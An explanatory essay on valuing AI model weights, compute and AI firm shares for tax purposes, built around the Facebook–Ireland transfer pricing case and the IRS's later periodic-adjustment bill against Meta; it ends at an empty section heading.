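# How tax authorities could value frontier model weights, compute and AI firms

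## When a tax needs a value, and how values are found

Tax valuation means putting a money figure on an asset so that a tax authority can compute what its owner owes. This is easy for an ordinary house or a listed share, because similar houses sell every week and an exchange quotes the share all day. The AI industry's main assets are the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up the most capable trained AI systems), the compute that trains and runs those models (chips, servers and data centers), and ownership of the firms that build them. These are harder to value because firms rarely sell weights, chips age quickly, and a few founders and investors hold much of the equity.

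### Flows and stocks

A tax on a flow, meaning an amount per period such as a year's sales or profit, can usually be based on payments that took place. If a firm billed its customers $10 million and paid $7 million to staff and suppliers, its profit was $3 million, and an auditor can check both numbers against other people's records. A tax on a stock, meaning an amount that exists at one moment such as the value of a building or a fortune, has no such payments to use. The owner of a warehouse who neither bought nor sold anything this year still owes property tax on it, so somebody has to estimate what it would sell for.

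Income taxes avoid much of this by waiting until an asset is sold. When a founder's shares rise from $1 million to $1 billion, the founder owes no US income tax on the gain until selling them, and the sale price then provides the value. This delays the tax and sometimes eliminates it. If the founder dies still holding the shares, the heir's gain is measured from their value on the day of death, so the earlier gain is never subject to income tax.

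Sometimes, though, the state cannot wait for a sale, or the only sale is between two arms of the same company.

| Occasion | What needs a figure | Figure that lowers the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer inside a corporate group | Weights or other technology moving to a subsidiary abroad | Low, if the asset is leaving a high-tax country |
| Yearly property assessment | Land and buildings, and in some places the equipment inside | Low |
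| Write-off | The part of an asset's cost used up each year | High, and as early as possible |
| Wealth or estate tax | Shares in AI firms | Low |
| Excess profits tax | The capital invested in the business | High |

Even a tax on a flow, such as profit, can depend on the value of a stock of assets. This happens with transfers between related companies, write-offs and excess profits taxes. When a US parent company sells technology to its own Irish subsidiary, tax law substitutes an arm's length price, the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on. When a firm buys $1 billion of chips, it swaps cash for equipment, and its true cost is the value the equipment loses each year. Legislatures set a schedule for writing off that cost instead of measuring the loss chip by chip, and the schedule may run faster or slower than the real decline.

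An excess profits tax falls on profit above a normal return, so it needs to know what the return is a return on. Suppose a firm earns $30 billion and the law treats 10 percent on capital as normal. If its capital is worth $100 billion, then $10 billion of the profit is normal and $20 billion is excess. If its capital is worth $250 billion, only $5 billion is excess. The firm earned the same money in both cases. (Some excess profits taxes compare profit with an earlier base period and avoid this particular difficulty.)

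### Fair market value

The usual standard in US tax law is fair market value. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Valuation of property; in general* (2012) defines it for the gift tax as the price at which property would pass from a willing seller to a willing buyer, when neither is under compulsion and both are reasonably informed. The price from a forced sale does not count, so the price a bankrupt operator gets for chips it must sell within a week does not determine the value of the same chips in another data center.

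The estate tax uses the same test. The Federal Regulations' *Definition of Gross Estate; Valuation of Property* sets the valuation date as the day the owner died, unless the executor elects an alternative that the statute allows. For a partnership or a one-owner business, the Federal Regulations' *Valuation of Interests in Businesses* calls for an appraisal of all the assets, including intangible ones and goodwill, and attention to the business's demonstrated earning capacity. Demonstrated earning capacity is a much better guide to the value of an old firm with steady profits than to that of a young AI lab, whose value depends almost entirely on earnings it has yet to make.

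The sale in the definition is hypothetical, which causes little trouble for most property because there are real sales of similar things to compare it with. For model weights, each condition is hard to meet. A leading lab is not willing to sell its best model at any ordinary price. A buyer can't easily become informed either, because a lab that let bidders study the weights closely would risk giving them away.

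### Three ways to value a rented building

Appraisers have three standard approaches, which a small office building with 5,000 square feet of floor space and reliable tenants can illustrate. The numbers are invented.

The cost approach starts with the cost of replacing the asset. The land would cost $300,000. Putting up the same building today would cost $1.1 million, but this one has lost about 30 percent of its value to age, which leaves $770,000. The total is $1.07 million.

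The market approach looks at what similar assets sold for. Three comparable buildings nearby sold in the past year for between $190 and $220 a square foot, which puts this one between $950,000 and $1.1 million. *Determining the Value of Donated Property* (1994), a US Internal Revenue Service guide for people who give property to charity, has headings for both comparable sales and replacement cost, as well as for the price the owner paid and the opinions of experts.

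The income approach asks what the asset will earn and converts those future sums into today's money. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, since a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime and next year's may never arrive. The conversion uses a yearly discount rate, r. If the asset pays C₁ after one year, C₂ after two and so on up to year n, its present value is:

PV = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

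Suppose the building brings in $100,000 a year after expenses for five years, and the owner expects to sell it for $1 million at the end. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the five years of income are worth about $399,000 today and the sale about $681,000, for a total of about $1.08 million.

The three approaches give similar values for buildings because construction costs, sale prices and rents constrain one another. If buildings sold for far more than they cost to build, developers would build more of them, and if prices rose far above what rents justified, buyers would look elsewhere. Without those constraints, the three values can differ by any amount, and an appraiser has to decide which to rely on. The cost approach does not account for demand, and the market approach requires comparable sales. The income approach always produces a value, but that value depends on a forecast and on a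 rate that someone has to choose.

The choice of discount rate matters moderately for the building. At 12 percent instead of 8, its value drops 14 percent, to $928,000. The choice matters much more when the money is far away. A payment of $1 million due in ten years is worth about $386,000 today at 10 percent and about $162,000 at 20 percent. A serious appraiser might defend either rate for a risky young business, and most of what an investor hopes to get from an AI lab is still years off.

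### Weights, compute and shares

Model weights are the numbers that a computer adjusts, step by step, during training until the model predicts its training data well. That data is split into tokens, which are short fragments of text. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) puts GPT-3's training data at roughly 240 billion tokens and the later Llama 3's at 15 trillion. The finished weights are stored as a file. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

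Model weights differ from machinery in ways that make them hard to appraise. Copying them costs almost nothing, whereas a second turbine costs about as much as the first, so an appraiser can't use the cost of a copy to estimate their value. That value also depends on secrecy. If the weights leak, the lab keeps its copy, but the copy loses much of its value. Weights never wear out, so an appraiser can't use wear to estimate depreciation either. They lose value when a better model appears, often within months. Weights also earn nothing without chips to run them and staff who know how to serve them, fix them and build the next model, so it is hard to tell how much of a lab's income comes from the weights themselves.

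Legal doubt can also make weights hard to value. Authors challenged Anthropic's use of their copyrighted books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and although the court held that training on the books was fair use, Faivre and Cen treat the wider dispute as unsettled. A buyer of weights would want a discount for this uncertainty, but no one knows how large it would be.

Compute is more familiar, because most of it is physical. A data center consists of land, a building, a high-capacity grid connection, backup power equipment, a cooling system that often uses water, and servers holding the chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Faivre and Cen explain that the chips are used both for training and for inference, which means running a finished model each time a user sends a query. The building may last for decades, while the chips can become outdated in a few years. A site can also carry obligations.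 In Ohio, large data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted power capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A busy site would use that much power anyway, but a buyer of an idle site would treat the obligation as a debt and deduct it from the price.

The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few US "hyperscalers", the companies with the most data center capacity, will spend $581 billion on capital investment in 2026. AI labs rent much of the compute they use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned initial public offering. If a tax applied to the ownership of data centers, the owner from whom a lab rents would often pay it first, and how much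 the owner could pass on to the lab would depend on their contract.

The third asset is equity, or shares in the firms themselves. Some AI developers are part of large listed companies, such as Alphabet and Meta, which the market values as a whole every trading day without pricing the AI separately. Others grew up as private companies owned by founders, employees and outside investors. These companies sell shares in funding rounds, and the press then reports a value for the entire firm. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, counting the new money. Those investors bought about 7 percent of the company, and the valuation applies the price they paid to all the other shares. That may be a fair guide, but new investors often receive protections that ordinary shares lack. Voting power also does not always match the amount invested.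 Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving Anthropic's founders largely in charge through a special class of share. When Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, 2026, it had not yet held its public sale, so the shares had no exchange price.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The ordinary corporate income tax has so far collected little from the leading labs. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, an October 2026 survey from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (Ramzanali 2026), says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

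Whether Anthropic is profitable depends on the measure. Its prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz nevertheless calls the company profitable. Cash flow in the first half of 2026 was a positive $3.9 billion, and he traces the loss to the rising price of Anthropic's own stock, which meant the company had to raise the recorded value of notes it had issued to investors. Neither the loss nor the cash flow is taxable income, which follows its own rules on write-offs, research spending and losses carried over from earlier years, so a lab can take in more cash than it spends and still owe little tax.

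Investors are paying for future profits. Fortune (2026) calculated in August that a $2 trillion Anthropic would need yearly profits of about $59 billion to $79 billion to match the price-to-earnings multiples it used for comparison, well beyond what the company was earning. A tax on the stock can reach the value of those future profits, which a tax on this year's profit misses, but only if someone can value the stock. Revenue is also a concern, because about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to a figure Ramzanali cites. If AI moves income from wages to capital, which US law taxes more lightly, receipts will fall.

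Proposals have multiplied accordingly. Ramzanali sets out 34 options for local, state and federal government, covering data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general tax reform, without recommending any single one. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, came out the same month and also surveys the proposals and what is at stake. Some of Ramzanali's options, such as a tax on data centers' electricity or on tokens, only require measuring a quantity, but a property tax on data centers or a wealth tax requires valuing the assets.

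According to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, while a narrower House proposal from Representative Greg Casar would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts. Senator Ron Wyden wants to limit tax benefits for new data centers and add an excise tax.

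Some people think AI does not need its own tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that such a tax cannot both slow AI much and raise substantial revenue, because slowing AI shrinks the tax base. They concede that a tax on a true windfall would not reduce the underlying investment, but think windfalls are hard to capture under the current system. They would prefer to tax capital income in general more heavily. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, thinks existing taxes on income and consumption can handle AI.

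Gordon and Patel may be right about new taxes, but tax authorities would still face the valuation problem. Corporate groups already move technology between countries, counties already assess data centers, and estates already owe tax on unlisted shares. Some of the general reforms that Gordon and Patel list, including a wealth tax, would require the state to find more values.

### The firm knows more, and wants different answers

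In nearly all of these cases, the tax authority depends on the taxpayer for its facts. The lab knows what its training runs cost, how good its next model is, what its customers have signed up for and when it plans to retire its chips. An official sees the tax return, perhaps a consultant's report, and later the lab's profits. By then the deadline for a correction may be near, and the lab can reply that nobody could have foreseen the profits.

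Whether a firm gains from a higher or lower valuation depends on the tax. In the earlier example, valuing a company's capital at $250 billion instead of $100 billion cut its excess profit by $15 billion. With an excess profits tax of 50 percent, the higher value would save the company $7.5 billion a year. If the same assets also bore a property tax of 1 percent, the higher value would add $1.5 billion to that bill. A company that had to use one value for both taxes would therefore choose $250 billion and accept the higher property tax. It would save on both taxes if it could report $250 billion to the authority collecting the excess profits tax and $100 billion to the one collecting the property tax.

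This need not involve lying, because when the honest range runs from $100 billion to $250 billion, an appraiser can defend either end with a reasonable discount rate and forecast. Governments also do not always challenge a low value. Many US states and localities give data centers property tax abatements to attract them, so the officials who set the bill may not be eager to raise it. The county assessor, the IRS and a foreign tax authority often each hold a different figure, while investors read a fourth in the prospectus.

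## Facebook's 2010 transfer to Ireland: one technology, three values

On September 15, 2010, Facebook gave its Irish subsidiary the right to use and develop its social network everywhere outside the United States and Canada. The subsidiary had to pay for these rights, but because Facebook owned it, the two did not really bargain over the price. Facebook valued the rights at $6.3 billion, and an economist working for the IRS valued them at $19.945 billion. The dispute went to the Tax Court, where US taxpayers can challenge a bill before paying it. In May 2025, Judge Pugh arrived at a value of $7.786 billion.

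Judge Pugh's U.S. Tax Court opinion in *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025) works through the calculation input by input and shows how careful people can reach valuations billions of dollars apart. Like many AI labs today, Facebook in 2010 was private, growing fast and valued mainly for its future profits.

### Transfer pricing and cost sharing

Transfer prices are the prices that companies in the same group charge each other, and they determine which country can tax the profit. If a technology will earn $10 billion abroad and the foreign subsidiary pays its US parent $9 billion for it, the United States can tax most of that profit, but at a price of $3 billion most of it stays abroad. In 2010 the United States taxed large corporate profits at 35 percent, while Ireland taxed trading profits at 12.5 percent. Facebook chose Dublin partly for its skilled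 workers and nearby markets, but the U.S. Tax Court found that a lower worldwide tax rate was also a reason.

Section 482 of the US tax code lets the IRS replace the price a corporate group sets between its own companies with an arm's length price. Ideally, the IRS would use the price from a similar deal between two unrelated companies. But companies seldom sell the core of their business to an outside company, so there is usually no such deal for valuable technology.

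Under Facebook's cost sharing arrangement, parent and subsidiary would both pay to develop the network's technology from the transfer date on, each in proportion to the benefit it expected, and each would own the results in its own territory. Facebook put Ireland's share for 2010 at 44 percent, based on three years of gross profit. The IRS's expert, Scott Newlon, projected gross profit indefinitely and got 53.5 percent. Pugh accepted Newlon's approach, with corrected inputs. A higher Irish share means the US parent bears less of the development cost and so deducts less from its US income.

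A subsidiary that shares future costs also owes a platform contribution payment for the technology the parent built before the arrangement began. Otherwise, the subsidiary could fund part of next year's research and get the foreign rights to ten years of earlier work for free.

Facebook's advisers at the accounting firm EY divided the $6.3 billion into about $1.7 billion for the existing technology, $4.1 billion for relationships with users, advertisers and app developers, and $0.5 billion for the brand. Facebook licensed the relationships and the brand under a separate contract, but Pugh valued everything together, and the disputed "payment" covers all three. Facebook's Irish subsidiary paid in yearly installments. The first was about $100 million, including a $95 million IOU to the parent.

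The tax at stake for 2010 alone was $1.73 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*, but applying the IRS's position to later years could have raised the bill by up to $9 billion.

### How the income method works

Some valuation methods in the IRS's regulations require a comparable deal, a recent purchase of the technology or a share price on an exchange. Facebook had none of these, which left methods that start from a forecast. The IRS chose the income method. It compares what the subsidiary would earn under cost sharing with what it would earn if it licensed the technology, and sets the payment so that the subsidiary is equally well off either way.

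A hypothetical Irish subsidiary expects sales of $200 million a year, forever. Under cost sharing, it spends $80 million a year on selling and $60 million on its share of development, leaving a profit of $60 million a year before it pays for the technology it started with. A constant profit that never ends is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, so at 15 percent this profit is worth $400 million today.

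If the subsidiary licenses the technology instead, it does the same selling, but the parent pays for all the development and collects a royalty. If an ordinary sales company earns its costs plus 10 percent, the subsidiary keeps $8 million a year and the parent gets the rest. Because the subsidiary no longer bears the risk of the research, its income is safer and gets a lower discount rate. At 8 percent, that income is worth $100 million.

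The payment is the difference, $300 million. If the parent asked for more, the subsidiary would be better off with a license. If it asked for less, the subsidiary would keep part of the profit from technology its parent had built.

| Assumption changed | Value under cost sharing | Value under a license | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Sales $15 million a year lower, same costs | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
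| Cost sharing discounted at 20 percent, not 15 | $300 million | $100 million | $200 million |
| Markup on selling of 15 percent, not 10 | $400 million | $150 million | $250 million |
| All three | $225 million | $150 million | $75 million |

None of these changes is outlandish, but together they remove three-quarters of the payment. The Facebook case turned on the same three inputs.

Facebook also attacked the method itself. Its lawyers argued that the subsidiary would get no more than a market rate of return on the money it put into risky research, and that independent companies would not agree to such terms. Pugh upheld the regulations. According to EY's *Tax Court rules for first time that income method is valid* (2025), the court held that the law requires a payment in line with the income from the deal itself, even if unrelated companies would have agreed on a different payment. A company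 therefore can't defeat the method merely by showing that nobody trades on such terms, which matters for any asset with no comparable sales.

### Whether Ireland contributed anything unusual

The income method gives one side all the profit above a routine return, so the IRS can use it only when the other side contributed no unusual technology. If both Facebook and its Irish subsidiary had contributed such technology, the regulations would have favored splitting the extra profit between them, and the subsidiary would have kept more of it.

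Facebook argued that its Irish subsidiary had contributed Octazen, a small business whose software imported people's email contacts so that the network could suggest friends. Facebook had bought Octazen in February 2010 for $375,000 plus three later payments. Both sides agreed that the software was a platform contribution, but they disputed who owned it. The US parent had recorded the purchase in its own books, and the group signed the papers moving the software to Ireland only in December 2010, with effect from March. The US Tax Court held that the software still belonged to the parent at the time of the main transfer in September. The subsidiary's 171 Dublin employees mostly did work such as ad sales and user support, which outside firms also do for a known return.

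The IRS wanted to count Facebook's user data as part of the technology, calling it the inventive force behind many of the site's features. Pugh disagreed, because the data only helped engineers decide what to build. The label did not change the method in this case, since Pugh valued the technology and the user relationships together. The case for counting an AI lab's training data as part of its technology would be stronger, because training turns the data directly into model weights.

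### The forecast and its "Other Revenue" line

The regulations require a best estimate of future income, normally the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Both sides started from a three-year plan that Facebook's managers showed the board in August 2010. The finance team had forecast worldwide revenue from the existing businesses (advertising and a virtual currency called Credits), aiming for a number that Facebook was as likely to beat as to miss. The forecast for 2013 was about $8.1 billion. Mark Zuckerberg thought the company should do better and told the team to make it $10 billion, so the team added a line called "Other Revenue" to fill the $1.9 billion gap.

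Nobody had a product in mind that would bring in the new revenue, and the managers listed thinking of some as a follow-up item. They planned for about 250 extra employees and almost no other costs, so about 92 percent of the new revenue would have been profit.

| Worldwide revenue, $ billion | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's main plan | 3.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Same plan without Other Revenue | 3.5 | 5.9 | 8.1 |
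| Goldman Sachs | 3.1 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| What happened | 3.7 | 5.1 | 7.9 |

The IRS had a respectable case for the $10 billion. Facebook had prepared the main plan for business rather than tax purposes, shown it to the board and shared it with outside investors. During the audit, in 2013, Facebook even told the IRS that this was the most likely scenario. Pugh called that statement the IRS's strongest point, but gave more weight to Zuckerberg and two finance staff, who explained at trial how the extra line had come about. These witnesses were not neutral, but Goldman Sachs, which was deciding whether to invest, had independently cut the 2013 figure by nearly a third.

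Pugh also had a legal reason for leaving out Other Revenue. The payment covers what the parent had built by September 2010. Products nobody had thought of yet would come from later research, and the Irish subsidiary would already be paying its share of that research. Including Other Revenue would have made the subsidiary pay twice for the same inventions.

Later revenue only moderately supports this part of the ruling. Revenue in 2013 was close to the finance team's number, but it reached $12.5 billion in 2014, so Zuckerberg's target was only a year early. Because the valuation runs to 2020 and beyond, a one-year delay is a smaller error than the 2013 comparison suggests.

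### The discount rate

Both sides used a standard formula, the capital asset pricing model:

discount rate = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

The risk-free rate is what a safe government bond pays, and the equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general. The experts agreed on 3.55 percent for the first and 6.7 percent for the second. Beta measures how strongly an investment's value moves with the whole market, so an investment with a beta of 2 moves twice as much as the market. Analysts normally compute beta from a share's past prices, but Facebook's shares were not yet listed.

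Newlon used the median beta of eight listed internet companies, 1.178, which gave a discount rate of 11.44 percent. He added 2 percentage points because Facebook was private and 1 because its foreign business was less mature, for a total of 14.44 percent. Facebook's side used research on late-stage startups to propose a beta of 2.36, which gave a rate of 19.36 percent.

The U.S. Tax Court found fault with both. Pugh agreed with Newlon's reasons for adding something, but Newlon had chosen the size of the additions by judgment alone. The startup data stopped in 2005 and grouped Facebook with companies like Build-A-Bear Workshop, a chain of toy shops. Averaging the two sides' betas gave roughly 2.0, which produced a discount rate of 16.95 percent. Another of Facebook's experts had reached 18.49 percent, which Pugh thought too high. The court said it was "fishing through the record" for a number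 in between. The midpoint was 17.72 percent, and Pugh adopted the nearly identical 17.7 percent from Facebook's original tax paperwork.

The result is defensible, but it is more a compromise between experts than a measurement, and another judge could have chosen 16 or 19 percent from the same evidence.

### The markup on Irish sales work

The remaining input was what Ireland would have earned as a licensee that sold advertising. Newlon found that independent advertising agencies earned a median markup of 13.9 percent over costs, but he used 8 percent because Facebook's subsidiary had been paying that markup to the group's sales offices in countries such as Britain and Germany. Facebook's expert Sanjay Unni argued for a commission of 21.3 percent, based on outside firms that resold Facebook's ads. Those resellers worked in minor markets where the median revenue was 10 cents per user, compared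 with $2.38 for all foreign markets, and they brought in less than 3 percent of foreign ad revenue.

The court chose the 13.9 percent return from Newlon's own agency study. *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling in Facebook*, a summary by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes this return as suited to a licensee. A licensee bears the risk of its local business, whereas a sales office that bills its costs plus 8 percent bears very little risk.

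Facebook had also told the Australian tax office, during an audit of its local sales company, that 8 percent was an arm's length markup. A low markup left less profit to tax in Australia. In the American case, Facebook instead wanted a high return for sales work, because that reduced what its Irish company owed the US parent. The two companies' jobs weren't identical, since the Irish company took on more risk than the Australian one.

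### Which input mattered most

The $7.786 billion reflects all of the corrections at once, but Newlon's model gives a rough idea of their relative effects. It assumed that profits after 2020 would grow 3 percent a year. Raising the discount rate from 14.44 to 17.7 percent reduces the 2010 value of those profits by roughly 40 percent, but that of a payment due in 2013 by only about 8 percent.

Removing Other Revenue also had a larger effect than its size suggests, because almost no costs were assigned to it. If half of Facebook's remaining 2013 revenue was profit, removing Other Revenue would cut total revenue by 19 percent and operating profit by about 31 percent. Newlon had also carried the 2013 profit margin forward, so the missing costs raised the profits he projected for every later year. The markup probably mattered less than either of the other two changes, since it applied only to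 the cost of selling.

One correction raised the value. Newlon had subtracted $9.8 billion for companies that Facebook might buy in the future, and Pugh reversed this subtraction. The other corrections must therefore have lowered the value by more than the $12.2 billion difference between Newlon's figure and the court's.

### Checking the tax figure against the share price

Facebook also had the accounting firm KPMG value its shares every quarter. A private company that grants stock options needs a value for its shares because section 409A of the tax code penalizes options priced below fair market value. For the third quarter of 2010, KPMG used the main plan, including Other Revenue, but doubted that Facebook would achieve it and raised the discount rate by 6 percentage points to 17 percent. In its reports from that year, KPMG valued the whole company at about $28.5 billion.

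Newlon used these reports to test his inputs. With his forecast and discount rate, he valued all of Facebook at about $30 billion, close to KPMG's figure and to press estimates based on private share sales. He argued that a lower forecast or a higher rate would give a value too low to match them. The IRS's lawyers added that Facebook had vouched for KPMG's methods to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings.

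Facebook answered that the match depended on the $9.8 billion deduction for acquisitions. Without it, the foreign business was worth $32.5 billion on Newlon's inputs, more than his figure for the entire company. Pugh concluded that Newlon had included the deduction to make his result look more balanced. The U.S. Tax Court noted that the board had approved KPMG's reports for setting staff pay, not for pricing a transfer to Ireland. Pugh then lowered the forecast and raised the rate, the two changes that Newlon had warned against.

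The share valuation implies a much higher figure than the court's. If the foreign business accounted for 44 percent of KPMG's $28.5 billion, matching Facebook's own estimate of Ireland's share of the benefits, it was worth about $12.5 billion. Some of the gap is legitimate, because a share price includes products that nobody has invented yet and the payment leaves Ireland a routine return for its own work. But some of it may come from counting doubts about the forecast twice, in both the projections and the discount rate. The 17.7 percent rate in Facebook's paperwork was KPMG's 17 percent plus 0.7 points for foreign risk, so it included the 6 points that KPMG had added because it distrusted the forecast. Newlon objected that Facebook's tax advisers had used that rate with their own, more cautious projections. Pugh removed the most doubtful revenue and still ended up at 17.7 percent. The opinion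 acknowledges this flaw in the rate, and Pugh had reached nearly the same number from the experts' betas, which makes the double counting less serious but doesn't rule it out.

AI labs also pay staff in shares, so the reports that value those shares give the IRS a figure from outside the transfer pricing file. Companies generally prefer a low value, because cheap options are more attractive to employees, so if a report implies a higher value than the company's tax return, the company can't easily dismiss it as sales talk.

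### Veritas, Amazon and the appeal

The IRS had lost two similar cases under older regulations. Veritas, a maker of storage software, charged its Irish subsidiary $118 million for existing technology, and the IRS argued that the price should have been $1.675 billion. Amazon charged a subsidiary in Luxembourg $254.5 million, and the IRS argued for about $3.5 billion. The Tax Court ruled on Veritas in 2009 and Amazon in 2017, and both times rejected the IRS's approach of valuing the transfer much like the sale of an entire business. In each case the court started from the company's preferred method, which used comparable licenses, and corrected the inputs. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the Amazon ruling in 2019.

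The regulations in the Facebook case date from 2009, and Miller & Chevalier describe them as an attempt to reverse those defeats. The old rules made a subsidiary pay for "pre-existing intangible property", and the new ones extend this to any "resource, capability, or right" that helps develop the shared technology. In the Facebook case the IRS finally won approval for its method, but it did much less well on the amount, because the court's value is only about 11 percent of the way from Facebook's figure to Newlon's. *Facebook Decision Enables IRS to Seek CWI Enforcement Against Meta* (Curtis, Avi-Yonah and Chamberlain, 2025) therefore counts it as the third case in which the IRS largely lost over the upfront value. But Andrew Silverman, a tax analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called it a "huge win for the IRS" in Bloomberg Tax's *IRS's Win in Long Tax Court Battle Also Has Upside for Facebook*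 (2025). Both descriptions are fair, because the method will apply to other companies but the inputs depend on each company's facts.

In December 2025 the two sides were still arguing over how to turn the court's opinion into a final tax bill, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). Meta, formerly Facebook, said in *Income Taxes*, the tax note in its 2025 annual report, that the court had not yet entered its decision and that either side could appeal to the Ninth Circuit once it did. By June 2026 Meta was using the ruling as a defense against a further IRS bill of about $16 billion, mostly over the same transfer. Meta called the new bill a "do-over", according to *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* (Moses, 2026).

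## Meta's $16 billion bill: repricing an asset after the profits are known

In September 2025, the IRS sent Meta a $15.95 billion bill for 2017 to 2019, its second over Facebook's 2010 transfer of technology to Ireland. Four months earlier, Judge Pugh had valued that transfer at $7.786 billion, based on the evidence available in 2010. The IRS instead started from what the Irish company went on to earn.

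TaxProf Blog reported the sum as tax and penalties together, while TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: Why the I.R.S. Wants $15 Billion From Meta* puts it at just under $16 billion before penalties and interest. If all of it is tax, the IRS must have added roughly $46 billion to $76 billion to Meta's US income, since the corporate rate was 35 percent in 2017 and 21 percent in the next two years. (This ignores credits and other offsets.)

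Meta disputed the entire bill in a Tax Court petition on December 4, 2025. The IRS has had rules for such "periodic adjustments" for more than three decades, as Bettge, Gerling and colleagues (2025) note in *Dreaming of Infallibility*, but this may be the first time it has used them. A month before the bill arrived, Curtis and colleagues had urged the IRS to use these rules. They wrote that, by Facebook's own calculations, the company came close to triggering an adjustment in 2016, when it still earned less abroad than in the United States. By 2019 its foreign pretax income appeared to be four times its US pretax income.

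### The 1986 rule

In 1986, Congress added a sentence to section 482 of the tax code requiring that when a company transfers an intangible asset to an affiliate, the income it receives be "commensurate with the income attributable to the intangible". *Periodic Adjustments and the Arm's Length Standard* (Blessing, 2025), a memo by a senior IRS lawyer numbered AM 2025-001, traces the history. Companies had been moving promising technology abroad early, for a low royalty, and then arguing that nobody could have foreseen its success. Even for technology that had already proved highly profitable, they often used typical industry royalty rates, which were based on much less profitable products. The House committee behind the change wanted the IRS to consider the profits that followed a transfer as well as the facts known at the time.

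Congress did not explain how this fitted with the arm's length price. The Treasury and the IRS tried to in a 1988 study known as the White Paper. They argued that unrelated companies also renegotiate when an asset does much better or worse than expected, so a later correction only copies what those companies do.

The evidence for this was thin. *All In* (Stevens and Armitage, 2025) points out that the White Paper drew on 60 license agreements but cited only two with renegotiation clauses, and only one, for a clothing trademark, that the parties had renegotiated. None of the 60 involved a lump-sum sale. The IRS nevertheless wrote periodic adjustments into its regulations, for licenses in 1994 and for cost sharing arrangements in 2009.

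### The return ratio

For a cost sharing arrangement like Facebook's, the test is a ratio, which the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out in detail:

return ratio = present value of the affiliate's actual profits ÷ present value of its investment

The investment is the affiliate's share of development costs plus its platform contribution payments. The profits are its operating profits before it deducts either. The IRS discounts both the investment and the profits to their value on the day the arrangement began. For a listed group, the discount rate is normally the average return its shareholders and lenders require. A ratio of 1 means the profits have repaid the investment with exactly that return.

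The IRS can't make a periodic adjustment while the ratio stays between 0.667 and 1.5. The range is narrower, 0.8 to 1.25, if the companies have not kept the required records.

In one example in the regulations, a US phone company and its foreign subsidiary develop technology for clearer calls. The subsidiary pays its share of development costs. It also pays for the parent's unfinished work: $40 million in Year 1 and $10 million a year for the next nine years. Sales begin in Year 4, and the discount rate is 15 percent.

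| Value at the start, $ million | Profits so far | Investment so far | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Year 5 | 124 | 138 | 0.90 |
| Through Year 6 | 340 | 155 | 2.20 |
| Through Year 7 | 526 | 171 | 3.09 |

Through Year 5 the subsidiary is inside the range, so the IRS cannot adjust the price. One very good year then pushes it well outside the range. The low early ratio does not show that the original price was right, because the costs come first and even an excellent technology has a ratio of zero until it makes money.

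Once the ratio leaves the range, the IRS can reprice the whole deal. It combines the actual profits with a forecast for the remaining years, then subtracts the subsidiary's development costs and an ordinary return on its other work, in this example 8 percent of costs. The remainder was worth $612 million at the start of the deal, while the payments the companies had agreed on were worth only about $88 million.

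The IRS next turns the $612 million into a share of profit. Total profits over the ten years are worth $927 million, so the parent should receive 66 percent of them. Through Year 6 that share is worth $224 million, but the subsidiary has paid $74 million. The $150 million shortfall, in Year 1 money, becomes an extra payment of $302 million in Year 6. The subsidiary owes another $275 million for Year 7, and the adjustments continue until the technology stops earning in Year 10.

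After the repricing, the subsidiary recovers its development costs with a 15 percent return and earns its ordinary 8 percent. The parent gets everything else, not just the profits above a ratio of 1.5. If the subsidiary had earned slightly less and finished at 1.49, it would have kept all its profits. A company near the limit therefore has a strong reason to delay income or bring forward spending.

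The platform contribution payment counts as investment, so a higher price at the start lowers the ratio later. Suppose Ireland's profits were worth $30 billion in 2010 money and its development costs $8 billion (both figures are invented). With a platform payment of $7.8 billion, close to Pugh's value, the ratio would be 1.9. With the $19.9 billion that the IRS's economist had proposed, it would be under 1.1, and Meta would be safe from a periodic adjustment. While the first case was still running, an analysis in Tax Notes suggested that Facebook might do better to accept the IRS's valuation, and that the IRS might do better to withdraw it and make a periodic adjustment instead.

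A company can't rely on the ratio to defend its original price, because the IRS can challenge that price even if later profits are ordinary. Miller & Chevalier note that the 2025 ruling rejected the idea that the periodic adjustment rules give taxpayers a safe harbor.

### The exceptions

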